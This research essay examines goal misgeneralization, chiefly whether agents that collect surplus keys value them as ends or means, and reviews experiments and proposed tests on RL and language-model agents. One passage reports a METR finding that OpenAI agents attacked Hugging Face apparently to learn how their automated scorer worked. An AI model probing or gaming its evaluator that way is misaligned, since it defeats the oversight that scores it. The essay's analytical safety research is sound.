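Shah and colleagues describe the 25-step agents' goal in the test as collecting apples and shields, although training sometimes rewarded these agents for collecting apples but never for collecting shields.

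The persistence was only partial, so the agents were probably not following a fixed rule of "shields first" regardless of whether there were monsters. However, the results are averages over eight agents. All eight may have shifted partly from shields to apples, or some may have stopped favouring shields while others carried on as before.

The belief reading is also plausible here. An agent that has hardly ever seen a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that they don't come back. If more monsters were on the way, stocking up on shields would be sensible. The experiment can't distinguish this caution from a liking for shields.

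We also can't conclude that the 100-step and 200-step agents valued shields only as a means. They had already practised on grids without monsters, where going for apples earned more than going for shields. They could have learned to ignore shields there as a second habit, without connecting shields to monsters at all. A rat in a devaluation test, by contrast, has never pressed the lever for a food it no longer wants, so it has to work out what to do from what it knows about the lever and the food.

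### A key in a maze with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the rat's situation in this respect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, without training it on the mazes. Its goal came from a prompt that asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model received the whole maze as a grid of symbols and a line stating whether it was carrying a key. To recognize that a key was useless, it only had to notice that there was no door.

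The researchers used three kinds of maze with keys. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch the key. The second had no door. In the third, there were two equally short routes to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The control for the third kind was the same mazes without the key. The researchers generated 100 runs for each of the first two kinds and 100 pairs of runs for the third, with a limit of 30 moves per run.

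| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs in which the model took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The model took the key in every run in which it needed one, but in only 17% of the runs without a door, so it mostly treated the key as a means of opening the door. Psychologists would call a rat's lever-pressing largely goal-directed if it fell this much after the reward was devalued. The runs in which the model took a key it had no use for need another explanation.

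Arghal and colleagues also report that 75% of the model's non-optimal moves in the mazes without a door went towards the key. This suggests that the key distracted the model even when the model didn't take it. But fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the 75% comes from a small number of moves. We would also need to know how many wrong moves lead towards the key by chance. If the key lies down the only side passage, for instance, almost any wrong turn will bring the agent closer to it. Removing the key from these mazes would have allowed a comparison, but the researchers used that kind of control only for the mazes with two routes.

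In those mazes, taking the key doesn't lengthen the trip, because both routes are as short as possible. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference would take it in about half. The percentages in the table fit 49 or 98 pairs of runs, not 100. Even with 49, a fair coin would give a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But the model might favour the key's route for some reason other than the key, such as a tendency to go right before it goes down. The control runs could settle this, but the researchers don't report how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it.

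They do report how much its paths overlapped. Of the squares that the model visited in either run of a pair, it visited an average of 65.6% in both. They conclude that the key made a substantial difference to the model's behaviour. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs through the same maze without a key would also differ, and we don't know by how much.

It isn't clear that the key hurt the model's performance in these mazes. The model reached the goal slightly less often when there was a key, but the gap is only two runs out of 49 or four out of 98, which could easily be chance. It also made slightly more optimal moves with the key there. Most of its errors must have had another cause, since it failed in about a quarter of runs even when there was no key.

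The model took a useless key in most runs when it could do so without a detour, but in only a minority when reaching the key generally required one. An agent with a weak preference for keys would do the same, because the preference could decide between two equally good routes but would rarely be strong enough to justify a detour. The reflex reading also predicts this pattern if the symbol for a key slightly raises the probability of any move towards it.

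Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model is acting on something like a reflex. They think it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that it doesn't always suppress such associations when they conflict with the goal in the prompt. If so, its tendency to pursue keys has a different origin from the key collector's, which came from rewards in the game itself.

The prompt is another possible source. The model received the same instructions in every kind of maze, including a section on keys and doors. Under the word "Important", that section states that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model may have misread this as an instruction to pick up any key it sees. The researchers could test this by shortening the instructions for mazes without a door, or by marking the key with a symbol that has no associations with games.

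Other changes that made no difference to the task did not significantly affect the model's performance. In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, and compared 300 pairs of original and altered mazes for each change. The results make it less likely that just any irrelevant change to a maze would have affected the model's behavior, and more likely that the key itself was responsible.

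Unlike the key collector, a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, drew on such reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) to study the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It judged that their main goal seemed to be to understand how their automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. GPT-OSS-20B also reasoned before each move, but Arghal and colleagues don't report what it wrote when it turned towards a useless key. It might have written that keys are usually worth having, that there could be a door somewhere, or nothing about the key at all.

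The results for keys come from this one small model, which the researchers ran at low reasoning effort because at higher effort it often failed to finish reasoning about large or crowded mazes. They also tested two stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, but only in mazes that had no keys and where fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking still backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it already knew about. These tests give some evidence about how the two models explored, but not about whether they would have gone for a useless key. The strongest models of 2026 might treat such a key quite differently.

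### What the model's internal states add

An agent can make a wrong move because it has the wrong goal, or because it has the right goal but the wrong picture of the maze. To investigate the second possibility, Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's picture of the maze in its activations, the numbers passed between the network's layers. They trained probes, small separate networks that use some of these activations to predict whether each square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

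The best probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got 39% right, while the more flexible probe got 76%. The activations therefore contain the information, but not in a simple form. The probe's best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was often wrong, though on average it was less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes.

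The researchers then worked out the best move on the decoded map and compared it with the model's move. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. If the decoded map is close to the model's internal representation of the maze, many of these errors came from inaccuracies in that representation, and we don't need to suppose that the model had the wrong goal or no goal.

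The reverse comparison weakens this argument. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real maze, depending on its size. Each map therefore accounts for most of the moves that the other doesn't, and the real maze does so somewhat better. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, we would expect that map to do better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to the model's internal map becoming less certain as mazes get harder, but it could also mean that the probe misses some of the information the model has about the maze.

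They try to allow for the uncertainty by considering up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. The decoded maps then explain more of the model's moves than the real maze does, but this is expected because having more positions to choose from makes it easier to find one that makes a given move look right.

The researchers also looked for plans in the model's activations. A probe predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy before the model had done any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible moves. Before the reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. The accuracy of decoding the overall map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and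 colleagues suggest that as the model reasons, its activations come to reflect the next move more than the whole maze.

These results don't directly address the useless key, because the researchers trained and tested their probes on mazes with a single goal and no keys, and "key" wasn't one of the things a probe could predict. The results make it plausible that the model has at least a rough picture of the maze and a rough plan. They don't show whether the plan included the key from the start or the model turned toward the key only when it was nearby. A natural next step would be to run the same probe in the mazes without a door and see whether it ever predicts that the square with the key is the goal.

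Even a positive result would need a further check, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues tested this with activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. If the replaced activations determine the model's choice, it should make the move that suits the other maze. Replacing activations in one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, even though the probes could read the goal's position from a single layer. Replacing them in every layer at once always changed the move.

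## What evidence would show whether keys are an end or a means?

An agent could go on fetching useless keys under any of the four readings, so making keys useless doesn't show whether they are an end or a means. Researchers could learn more by changing how much the agent must give up to get a key, comparing it with agents whose goals they know, retraining it, or testing its skills one at a time. They could also look inside the network. All of these methods require some assumption about how the agent plans.

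### What would the agent give up for a key?

If an agent values keys for themselves, there should be a limit to how far out of its way it will go for one. A price test looks for that limit. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor and already holds a key. The only chest is $c$ squares to its right, and a single surplus key is $k$ squares to its left. A chest is worth 1 to the agent, a key is worth $w$, and play continues after the last chest. If the agent takes the key first, it reaches the key on move $k$ and the chest on move $2k+c$. If it opens the chest first, it reaches the chest on move $c$ and the key on move $2c+k$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, taking the key first is better if $w$ is greater than

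$$w^* = \frac{\gamma^{-k}-\gamma^{k}}{\gamma^{-c}-\gamma^{c}} \approx \frac{k}{c}.$$

The approximation is very close over short distances when $\gamma$ is 0.999. An agent that values a key half as much as a chest should therefore take the key first whenever the key is less than half as far away as the chest. The experimenter moves the key further away until the agent goes to the chest first, then divides the key's distance at that point by $c$ to get $w$. If the agent has one stable value per key, repeating this with the chest at a different distance should give the same $w$.

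The table gives the approximate distance at which different agents would stop taking the key first.

| Agent | Chest 4 squares away | Chest 8 squares away |
|---|---|---|
| Values a key at half a chest | 2 | 4 |
| Values a key as much as a chest | 4 | 8 |
| Values only chests, takes all keys first | No limit | No limit |
| Values only chests, first takes any key within ten squares | 10 | 10 |
| Values only chests, acts as if one more lay just beyond the key | 3 | 7 |
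| Values only chests, acts as if two more lay just beyond the key | 10 | 22 |

With the chest four squares away, the ten-square rule and the belief in two more chests both give a limit of 10, so a test has to move the chest as well as the key. Moving the chest reveals the ten-square rule, because the implied value of a key falls from 2.5 chests to 1.25. The belief in extra chests is harder to detect. An agent that believes in one more chest behaves almost exactly like one that values a key as much as a chest, and an agent that believes in two more behaves like one that values a key at roughly two and a half chests.

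A reflex can also produce a consistent trade-off between keys and chests. A network that heads for whichever object is closer will switch when the two are equally far away, as if a key were worth one chest. Walls can help distinguish a reflex from planning because they can make a key that looks close on the screen many steps away. The choices of an agent that plans a route should depend on the number of steps, while a reflex might respond to how close the key looks.

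In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues compared these two distances in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. In the test mazes it could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. They studied 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. They predicted the agent's choice from the number of steps from that square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of held-out runs, compared with 71.4% if they always predicted the cheese.

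They concluded that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the agent to pursue it, since straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. But the evidence is thin. The two distances are closely correlated, and leaving out straight-line distance lowered prediction accuracy only to 81.7%. In twelve other networks, trained with the cheese in smaller or larger regions, more steps to the cheese always made the agent less likely to go there. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of the twelve and the opposite effect in one.

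An experimenter could separate straight-line distance from walking distance by putting a surplus key two squares away through a wall but twelve steps away on foot. If an agent sets off for that key as readily as for one two steps away, it is probably reacting to what it sees, though it might be a planner that judges routes badly.

If the longest detour the agent will take for a key is about the same across many mazes, we can say that it wants keys in the behavioural sense, because that one number summarizes its choices. This wouldn't show that the network ranks outcomes by the keys they contain. If the longest detour varies between mazes, that is evidence against keys being an end, but only if we also assume that the agent can measure distances well enough to act on its values.

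### Comparing the agent with agents built by hand

Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with a perfect key collector and a perfect chest-opener. Neither represents the bad-plan explanation, so the comparison also needs a hand-coded agent that values only chests but collects all the keys first. Another agent could value keys and chests alike, and another could value only chests but assume that more chests are always nearby.

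An experimenter would put the trained agent in many mazes and check at each square which hand-coded agents would have made the same move. At most squares they would all make the same move, so only the squares where they disagree are informative. Mini and colleagues had the same problem when they studied an agent trained to find cheese. They had to drop nearly half of their 10,000 sampled mazes, because the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner never diverged or the cheese was in the region where it had been placed during training.

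Once the experimenter has specified the hand-coded agents, a few squares where they would move differently are enough to tell which one the trained agent more closely resembles. Suppose that at one such square in each of ten mazes, the agent that values keys and chests equally would go right and the agent that takes all keys first would go left, and that each makes the other move by accident 5% of the time. If the trained agent goes left in eight of the ten mazes, that result is $19^{6}$, or about 47 million, times more probable under the "keys first" rule than under the equal-value rule.

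That number can mislead if the list of candidates is incomplete. If the trained agent follows a bad plan that isn't on the list, the comparison will strongly favour the least wrong candidate. But adding more bad planners can make the list too flexible, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that for any behaviour, some planner will fit it. A partial solution is to let supporters of each reading adjust their agent on one set of mazes and then predict the moves in a fresh set. A reading that needs a new exception for every new set of mazes will predict badly. Fresh mazes can't distinguish between two readings that make the same predictions everywhere.

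Abdel Sadek and colleagues come close to this comparison when they score each agent by the true goal and then look for signs of the proxy. They also use agents trained only on surplus-key mazes as a stand-in for the perfect chest-opener, and treat those agents' return as the highest to expect because some of the test mazes are unsolvable. This is a reasonable benchmark for returns, but those agents have learned habits of their own, so a hand-coded agent is better because we know what it values. Returns are also too coarse a measure, since an agent that takes all the keys and one that takes only those it needs can open the same chests and earn returns that differ by a few percent.

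### How quickly can retraining stop the detours?

In a retraining test, an experimenter would train a finished key collector a little further in mazes with surplus keys and record how quickly its detours decline. The experimenter would also train a fresh network in the same mazes for comparison. If the key collector improves much faster, it probably already had most of the skills it needs, which is what Shah and colleagues mean by a capability.

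Learning speed is hard to interpret, though. At a discount factor of 0.999, an eight-move detour reduces the agent's return by less than 1%, so the reward hardly discourages it. The agent might then learn slowly because the correction is weak, regardless of whether it values keys or can't count them. Mazes with time limits would give a clearer result, because if every detour makes the agent miss a chest, slow learning is better evidence that the habit is hard to change.

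Fast repair doesn't favour one reading either, because the extra training penalizes the detours whatever causes them. A more useful test is whether the repair carries over to another subgoal. Suppose the original game also has gates that each use up a token, and the agent earns reward for opening gates as well as chests. Keys and tokens are both scarce in training. The experimenter then retrains the agent with surplus keys but scarce tokens, and tests it with surplus tokens.

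If the agent collected too much of everything because it never compared what it held with what it could still use, fixing that flaw should also stop it from collecting surplus tokens. If it had come to value keys and tokens separately, learning to value keys less would give it no reason to leave tokens alone. A repair that carried over from keys to tokens would therefore support the plan reading, though it could also carry over just because the network represents the two objects similarly. A repair that didn't carry over would be much less informative, because the agent might instead have a separate rule for each object, a separate assumption about how scarce each one is, or a separate reflex.

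The existing experiments with coins and surplus keys included the corrective mazes from the start of training, so they don't show how an already trained agent would respond to them. In their game with cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer ordinary training made the agent only slightly more robust. This suggests that more of the same experience does little to correct the agent, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a short course of the right examples.

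*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes a procedure that starts from an agent that already has the problem. The researchers pause training partway, sample the agent's behaviour, and ask a large language model (LLM) to analyse it for failures. They use this feedback to build a new reward model and continue training with it. This could be a practical way to repair an agent, but it would be a poor test of whether the agent treated keys as an end or a means, because the new reward can penalise key-collecting directly. The retraining test needs to keep the original reward and change only the mazes.

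### Is the whole worse than its parts?

An agent might fail to open chests efficiently because it lacks a skill, or because it has the skills and doesn't use them for that purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by testing each skill alone, predicting how well the model would do the whole task if it used those skills fully, and comparing the prediction with what it did. They define goal-directedness as

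$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{A-B}{C-B},$$

where $A$ is the model's average return on the whole task, $B$ is the average return from acting at random, and $C$ is the best average return that any policy with the model's level of skill could earn. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its skills allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of what little skill it has.

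The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could learn a block's height only by measuring it, which it could do as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. For a 9 cm block the typical error is 0.9 cm, which is about the average gap between neighbouring heights when there are five blocks, so measuring each block once is often not enough to find the two tallest.

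To find out how accurately a model measured, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the simulated towers average 17.3 cm and the model's real towers average 16.4 cm, the model's score is $(16.4-15)/(17.3-15)$, or about 0.61.

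Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. No model was clearly making full use of its skills in the tower task or in a longer task that combined measuring, planning and building, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what its skills allowed. (These were models from early 2025, so the scores may not describe current ones.)

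The researchers also checked whether the models did worse only because the larger task involved a longer text. They led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organize the task themselves. So text length can't fully explain the worse performance, though it may account for some of the poor results of the smallest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

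For the key collector, the separate skills would include walking to a key, walking to a chest while holding a key, and working out how many keys it needs. The first two are easy to test alone. To test the third, an experimenter could put a key and a chest at equal distances from the agent and vary how many keys it holds and how many chests remain. An agent that can compare the two numbers and whose only goal is to open chests should tend to choose the key when it needs one and the chest when it doesn't.

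If the agent does well on all three tests but still takes surplus keys in full mazes, it isn't opening chests as well as its skills allow. On the end reading, this is because it also wants keys. On the plan reading, an agent that takes surplus keys either fails the counting test or can count but doesn't apply the result when the maze is more complicated. Everitt and colleagues say their method works only if the model understands how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise a low score may come from poor planning. Their models wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could read it and confirm that the models nearly always had the right approach. This check isn't possible for a network that outputs only moves.

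An agent that likes keys may choose the key even when it knows that it has enough, so it could fail the counting test without lacking the skill. The goal-directedness score also depends on which skills we count. A bad planner will score high if we include "knowing when to stop", because its performance on the whole task then matches its performance on the parts, and low if we leave that skill out.

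The language models also sometimes collected too much. Everitt and colleagues used the number of measurements in the single-block task as another sign of motivation, since each extra measurement helps less than the one before. But the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, and a count of surplus measurements would have made them look very keen on accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the count doesn't show whether a model repeats an action out of habit or by deliberate choice. A count of surplus keys has the same problem.

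*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* splits a task into stages instead of testing each skill alone. When a locked door blocked the way, 98.6% of the model's moves were optimal while it was fetching the key, 99.2% on the way to the door, and 99.2% on the way to the goal. The model could carry out each stage within the whole task, so lack of skill is an unlikely reason for its detours to useless keys. However, the results don't show whether it could recognize that a key was useless.

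### Two proxies in one network

A single signal from inside the network can also be misleading, as the CoinRun agent shows. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of the course, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the course than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also traced which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

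The agent ran on through the permeable wall in all 114 cases. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or turned back, so someone who looked only at the critic would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

A similar test for keys would compare the critic's value estimates for two images that differ only in how many keys the agent holds, when it already has enough for every chest. An extra key can't increase the agent's reward, so an accurate critic should give both images the same value. If the estimate rises, the critic wrongly predicts more reward from the extra key. This looks more like a false belief than a liking for keys, because the critic was trained to predict reward and only chests provide it. But the actor may not have the same error, and the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves after training. An unchanged estimate would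 be just as inconclusive, since the actor could still have learned to go for every key.

### Could editing the network reveal what it wants?

A more direct test is to change the network's activations and watch what the agent does. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of activations, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 that were active near the cheese's position.

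To check whether these channels affected the agent's choices, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

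The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per move (a geometric mean) that the agent would go straight to a target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

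A similar edit could activate the network's representation of a key at an empty square and make the key collector walk there. That would be strong evidence that this representation guides the agent's movements. But all four readings predict the same result. The agent would go to the square whether it values keys, takes all keys first, assumes it will need the key, or reacts to anything resembling a key.

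Erasing the keys from the network's activations would also fail to separate the readings. Mini and colleagues tried this with cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the agent moved, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes it behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese, so the edit seems mostly to have hidden the cheese rather than reduced the agent's desire for it. Adding the vector didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, which also fits an edit to perception, since the agent could already see the cheese.

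To test whether keys are a means, researchers would need to change what makes keys useful without changing the keys themselves. They could look for activations that represent the number of chests left or keys held, and edit them so that the network represents more keys than it needs. If the agent then stops collecting keys, it was pursuing them at least partly because they were useful. If it continues, it may value keys for themselves, but it may also be following a fixed rule, reacting by reflex or not using those activations at all. To identify a rule, researchers would have to find the agent's plan inside the network, as some have done with agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

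A failed edit is weak evidence, because a network can store the same information in several places. In the language model that picked up useless keys, even edits across all layers worked only where the text described the maze or just before the model gave its move.

Researchers can test the belief reading by decoding a map of the maze from the agent's activations. In mazes with few walls, 88.4% of the language model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, but in the densest mazes the figure was only 37.4%. The model made most of its mistakes in the denser mazes, where false beliefs explain them least well. For the key collector, researchers would try to decode the number of chests from the network's activations. A count consistently higher than the true number would support the belief reading, as long as the same activations also affected the agent's moves.

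### Why one trained agent is not enough

The results of even a perfect set of tests on one agent might not apply to another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that such agents generalize by colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes.

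They first noticed that shrinking the game's picture before the agent sees it made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So they drew new objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each in the same 1,000 mazes.

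Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This seems to be because computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the image's red channel, its green channel or both. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line, whatever it has learned about shape. When the researchers made agents choose between a red line and a green one on a black background, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

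Neither "it wants yellow things" nor "it wants lines" describes these agents well. The same could be true of "it wants keys" and "it wants chests", if the network learned some feature of the image that keys happen to share. The colour channel doesn't explain everything, since an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

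Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often an agent touched an object by accident. On its way to a yellow line, an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. An experimenter could measure accidental pickups of surplus keys the same way, by making some of them invisible and counting how many the agent still picks up.

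Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one with 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. If one agent in 500 has an unusual preference, a researcher who trains ten agents has only a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

Langosco and colleagues say the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several random seeds, so key-collecting is probably not a fluke. But agents that all collect surplus keys might do so for different reasons. Suppose half of them valued a key as much as a chest and the other half didn't value keys at all. If researchers tested how agents trade keys against chests and averaged the results, a key would appear to be worth half a chest, which would be true of none of the agents. Researchers therefore need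 to test many agents and report each one's result separately.

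## Can the error be located in an agent built with separate levels?

The key collector's network turns each image directly into a move, so researchers can't identify which part of it decides to fetch a key. Hierarchical reinforcement learning produces agents with a separate component for this, the manager, which sets a subgoal such as "get a key". Another component, the worker, chooses the moves that carry it out. If an agent like this collected surplus keys, researchers could record which subgoal it was following at each step, and replace either component to see whether the detours stopped. These tests would show which component was at fault, but they might not show whether the agent had a wrong goal or a bad plan.

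### Options, managers and workers

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses "option" for a course of action that can last several steps. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option, then picks the next when that one ends.

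In keys and chests, "get a key" could be an option that ends when the agent picks up a key. The agent would collect surplus keys if the higher-level policy picked this option too often, or if the option's termination condition were wrong. For example, if the option ended only when no keys were left, the agent would take every key after a single sensible choice to get one.

An agent with options also has a simple form of memory, because its next move depends on which option it is following as well as on what it sees. So it can commit to fetching a key and turn to the chests later, which the key collector's network can't do.

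Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, gave the levels different rewards. A worker earns reward for reaching the subgoal its manager set, even if that subgoal was a mistake. If the worker misses the subgoal but achieves what the manager needed, it earns nothing. They call this reward hiding. It allows a worker to become skilled before the manager has learned which subgoals are useful. It also means a worker that fetches a useless key has done its job if the manager set that subgoal.

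Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a neural network. Their manager doesn't name objects. It outputs a direction in which the network's internal summary of the game should change over the next ten steps. The worker learns to maximize

$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the game, $R^I_t$ is the return from moving in the manager's direction, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A worker that learned only from following the manager did worse than one that also learned from the game. But a worker that learns from the game can develop its own attraction to keys, which makes a fault harder to locate.

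Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the whole network together to maximize reward. They chose not to because the manager's output would then have been just another set of internal numbers, which need not correspond to a subgoal.

The agent in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) is easier to inspect because its manager chooses from a list of objects on the screen. The worker receives the screen with the chosen object's position marked and earns reward for reaching that object. The researchers tested the agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders, avoids a skull, and fetches a key to open a door. They trained the worker on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both the manager and the worker for another 2 million. The manager picked the key more and more often, and the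 worker learned to reach it.

In one test run, the manager picked the key, but the worker ran into the skull and died. The manager then picked a ladder, the key and the door, and the worker reached all three. An observer who saw only the death couldn't have told whether the agent was trying to reach the key. The record of subgoals shows that it was, and that the worker failed to get there.

In this game, though, the key is partly an end in itself, because picking it up earns 100 points and opening the door earns another 300. A manager that valued the key for itself would therefore have learned the game's rewards correctly. To study surplus keys with this agent, researchers would have to remove the reward for the key.

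### Every part can be optimal while the whole is not

An agent can behave wastefully even if neither component is doing its own job badly. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, shows how. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. The overall policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits this division earns more reward. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Without discounting, this means that the policy for subtask $i$ maximizes

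$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t + \tilde R_i(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where the sum runs until the subtask ends, and $\tilde R_i$ is a bonus or penalty that the programmer attaches to the state in which it ends. MAXQ looks for recursively optimal policies because the agent can learn each one without knowing what the subtask is for, and can reuse it elsewhere.

Dietterich's example is a robot that starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the next, losing 1 point per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The first subtask is to leave the room, and the second is to reach the goal. If both doors count equally as exits, the robot learns to use the nearer one. But the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one, so from some squares the robot should walk further to reach the upper door. From those squares its route is too long, even though both of its policies are optimal for their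 own subtasks.

The same thing can happen with keys. Suppose that an agent without a key stands in this corridor:

```
 key     .   agent   .     .    key   chest
 -2     -1     0    +1    +2    +3    +4
```

The manager sets two subgoals, first to get a key and then to reach the chest. The worker fetches the nearest key, two squares to the left, then walks six squares right to the chest. On the way it crosses the square with the other key and picks that up automatically. It uses eight moves and ends up with two keys for one chest. If it had gone right from the start, it would have used four moves and picked up only one key.

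To an observer, this agent looks much like the key collector, because it walks away from a chest and opens it only after taking every key. But its manager set the subgoal of getting one key when the agent had none, and its worker fetched a key as quickly as possible.

Dietterich's remedy is to set $\tilde R$ to the value of what comes next. The chest is six moves from the left key and one from the right key, so the programmer attaches −6 to the left key and −1 to the right. The worker then compares −2 − 6 = −8 with −3 − 1 = −4, and goes right. However, the programmer has to know these values, and Dietterich says that in practice the programmer must usually guess them.

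The problem doesn't arise if each subtask can end in only one state. If the manager had to name a particular key, the worker would have no choice of key, and sending the worker left would be the manager's mistake. So whether the detour is any one component's fault depends on how the designer divided the task.

A badly defined subtask can also make an agent look incompetent. Suppose the robot can walk back to the first room, and leaving the second room counts as finishing the second subtask. From most squares, the robot will then go back and forth between the rooms forever, completing every subtask it starts but never reaching the goal.

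### Replacing one component at a time

To find out which component is responsible for surplus keys, an experimenter could replace each one with a hand-coded version. A correct manager would ask for a key only if the agent held fewer keys than there were chests left to open. A correct worker would take the shortest route to the requested object and then stop. There are four combinations to run in mazes with surplus keys:

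| | Trained worker | Correct worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained manager** | The original agent, which makes detours for surplus keys | Any remaining detours come from the manager's subgoals |
| **Correct manager** | Any remaining detours come from the way the worker carries out its subgoals | No detours, if the hand-coded parts work |

The informative results are those from the two mixed agents:

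| Trained manager, correct worker | Correct manager, trained worker | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Detours | No detours | The manager asks for surplus keys |
| No detours | Detours | The worker goes for keys when the manager asks for something else |
| Detours | Detours | Each component causes detours without the other |
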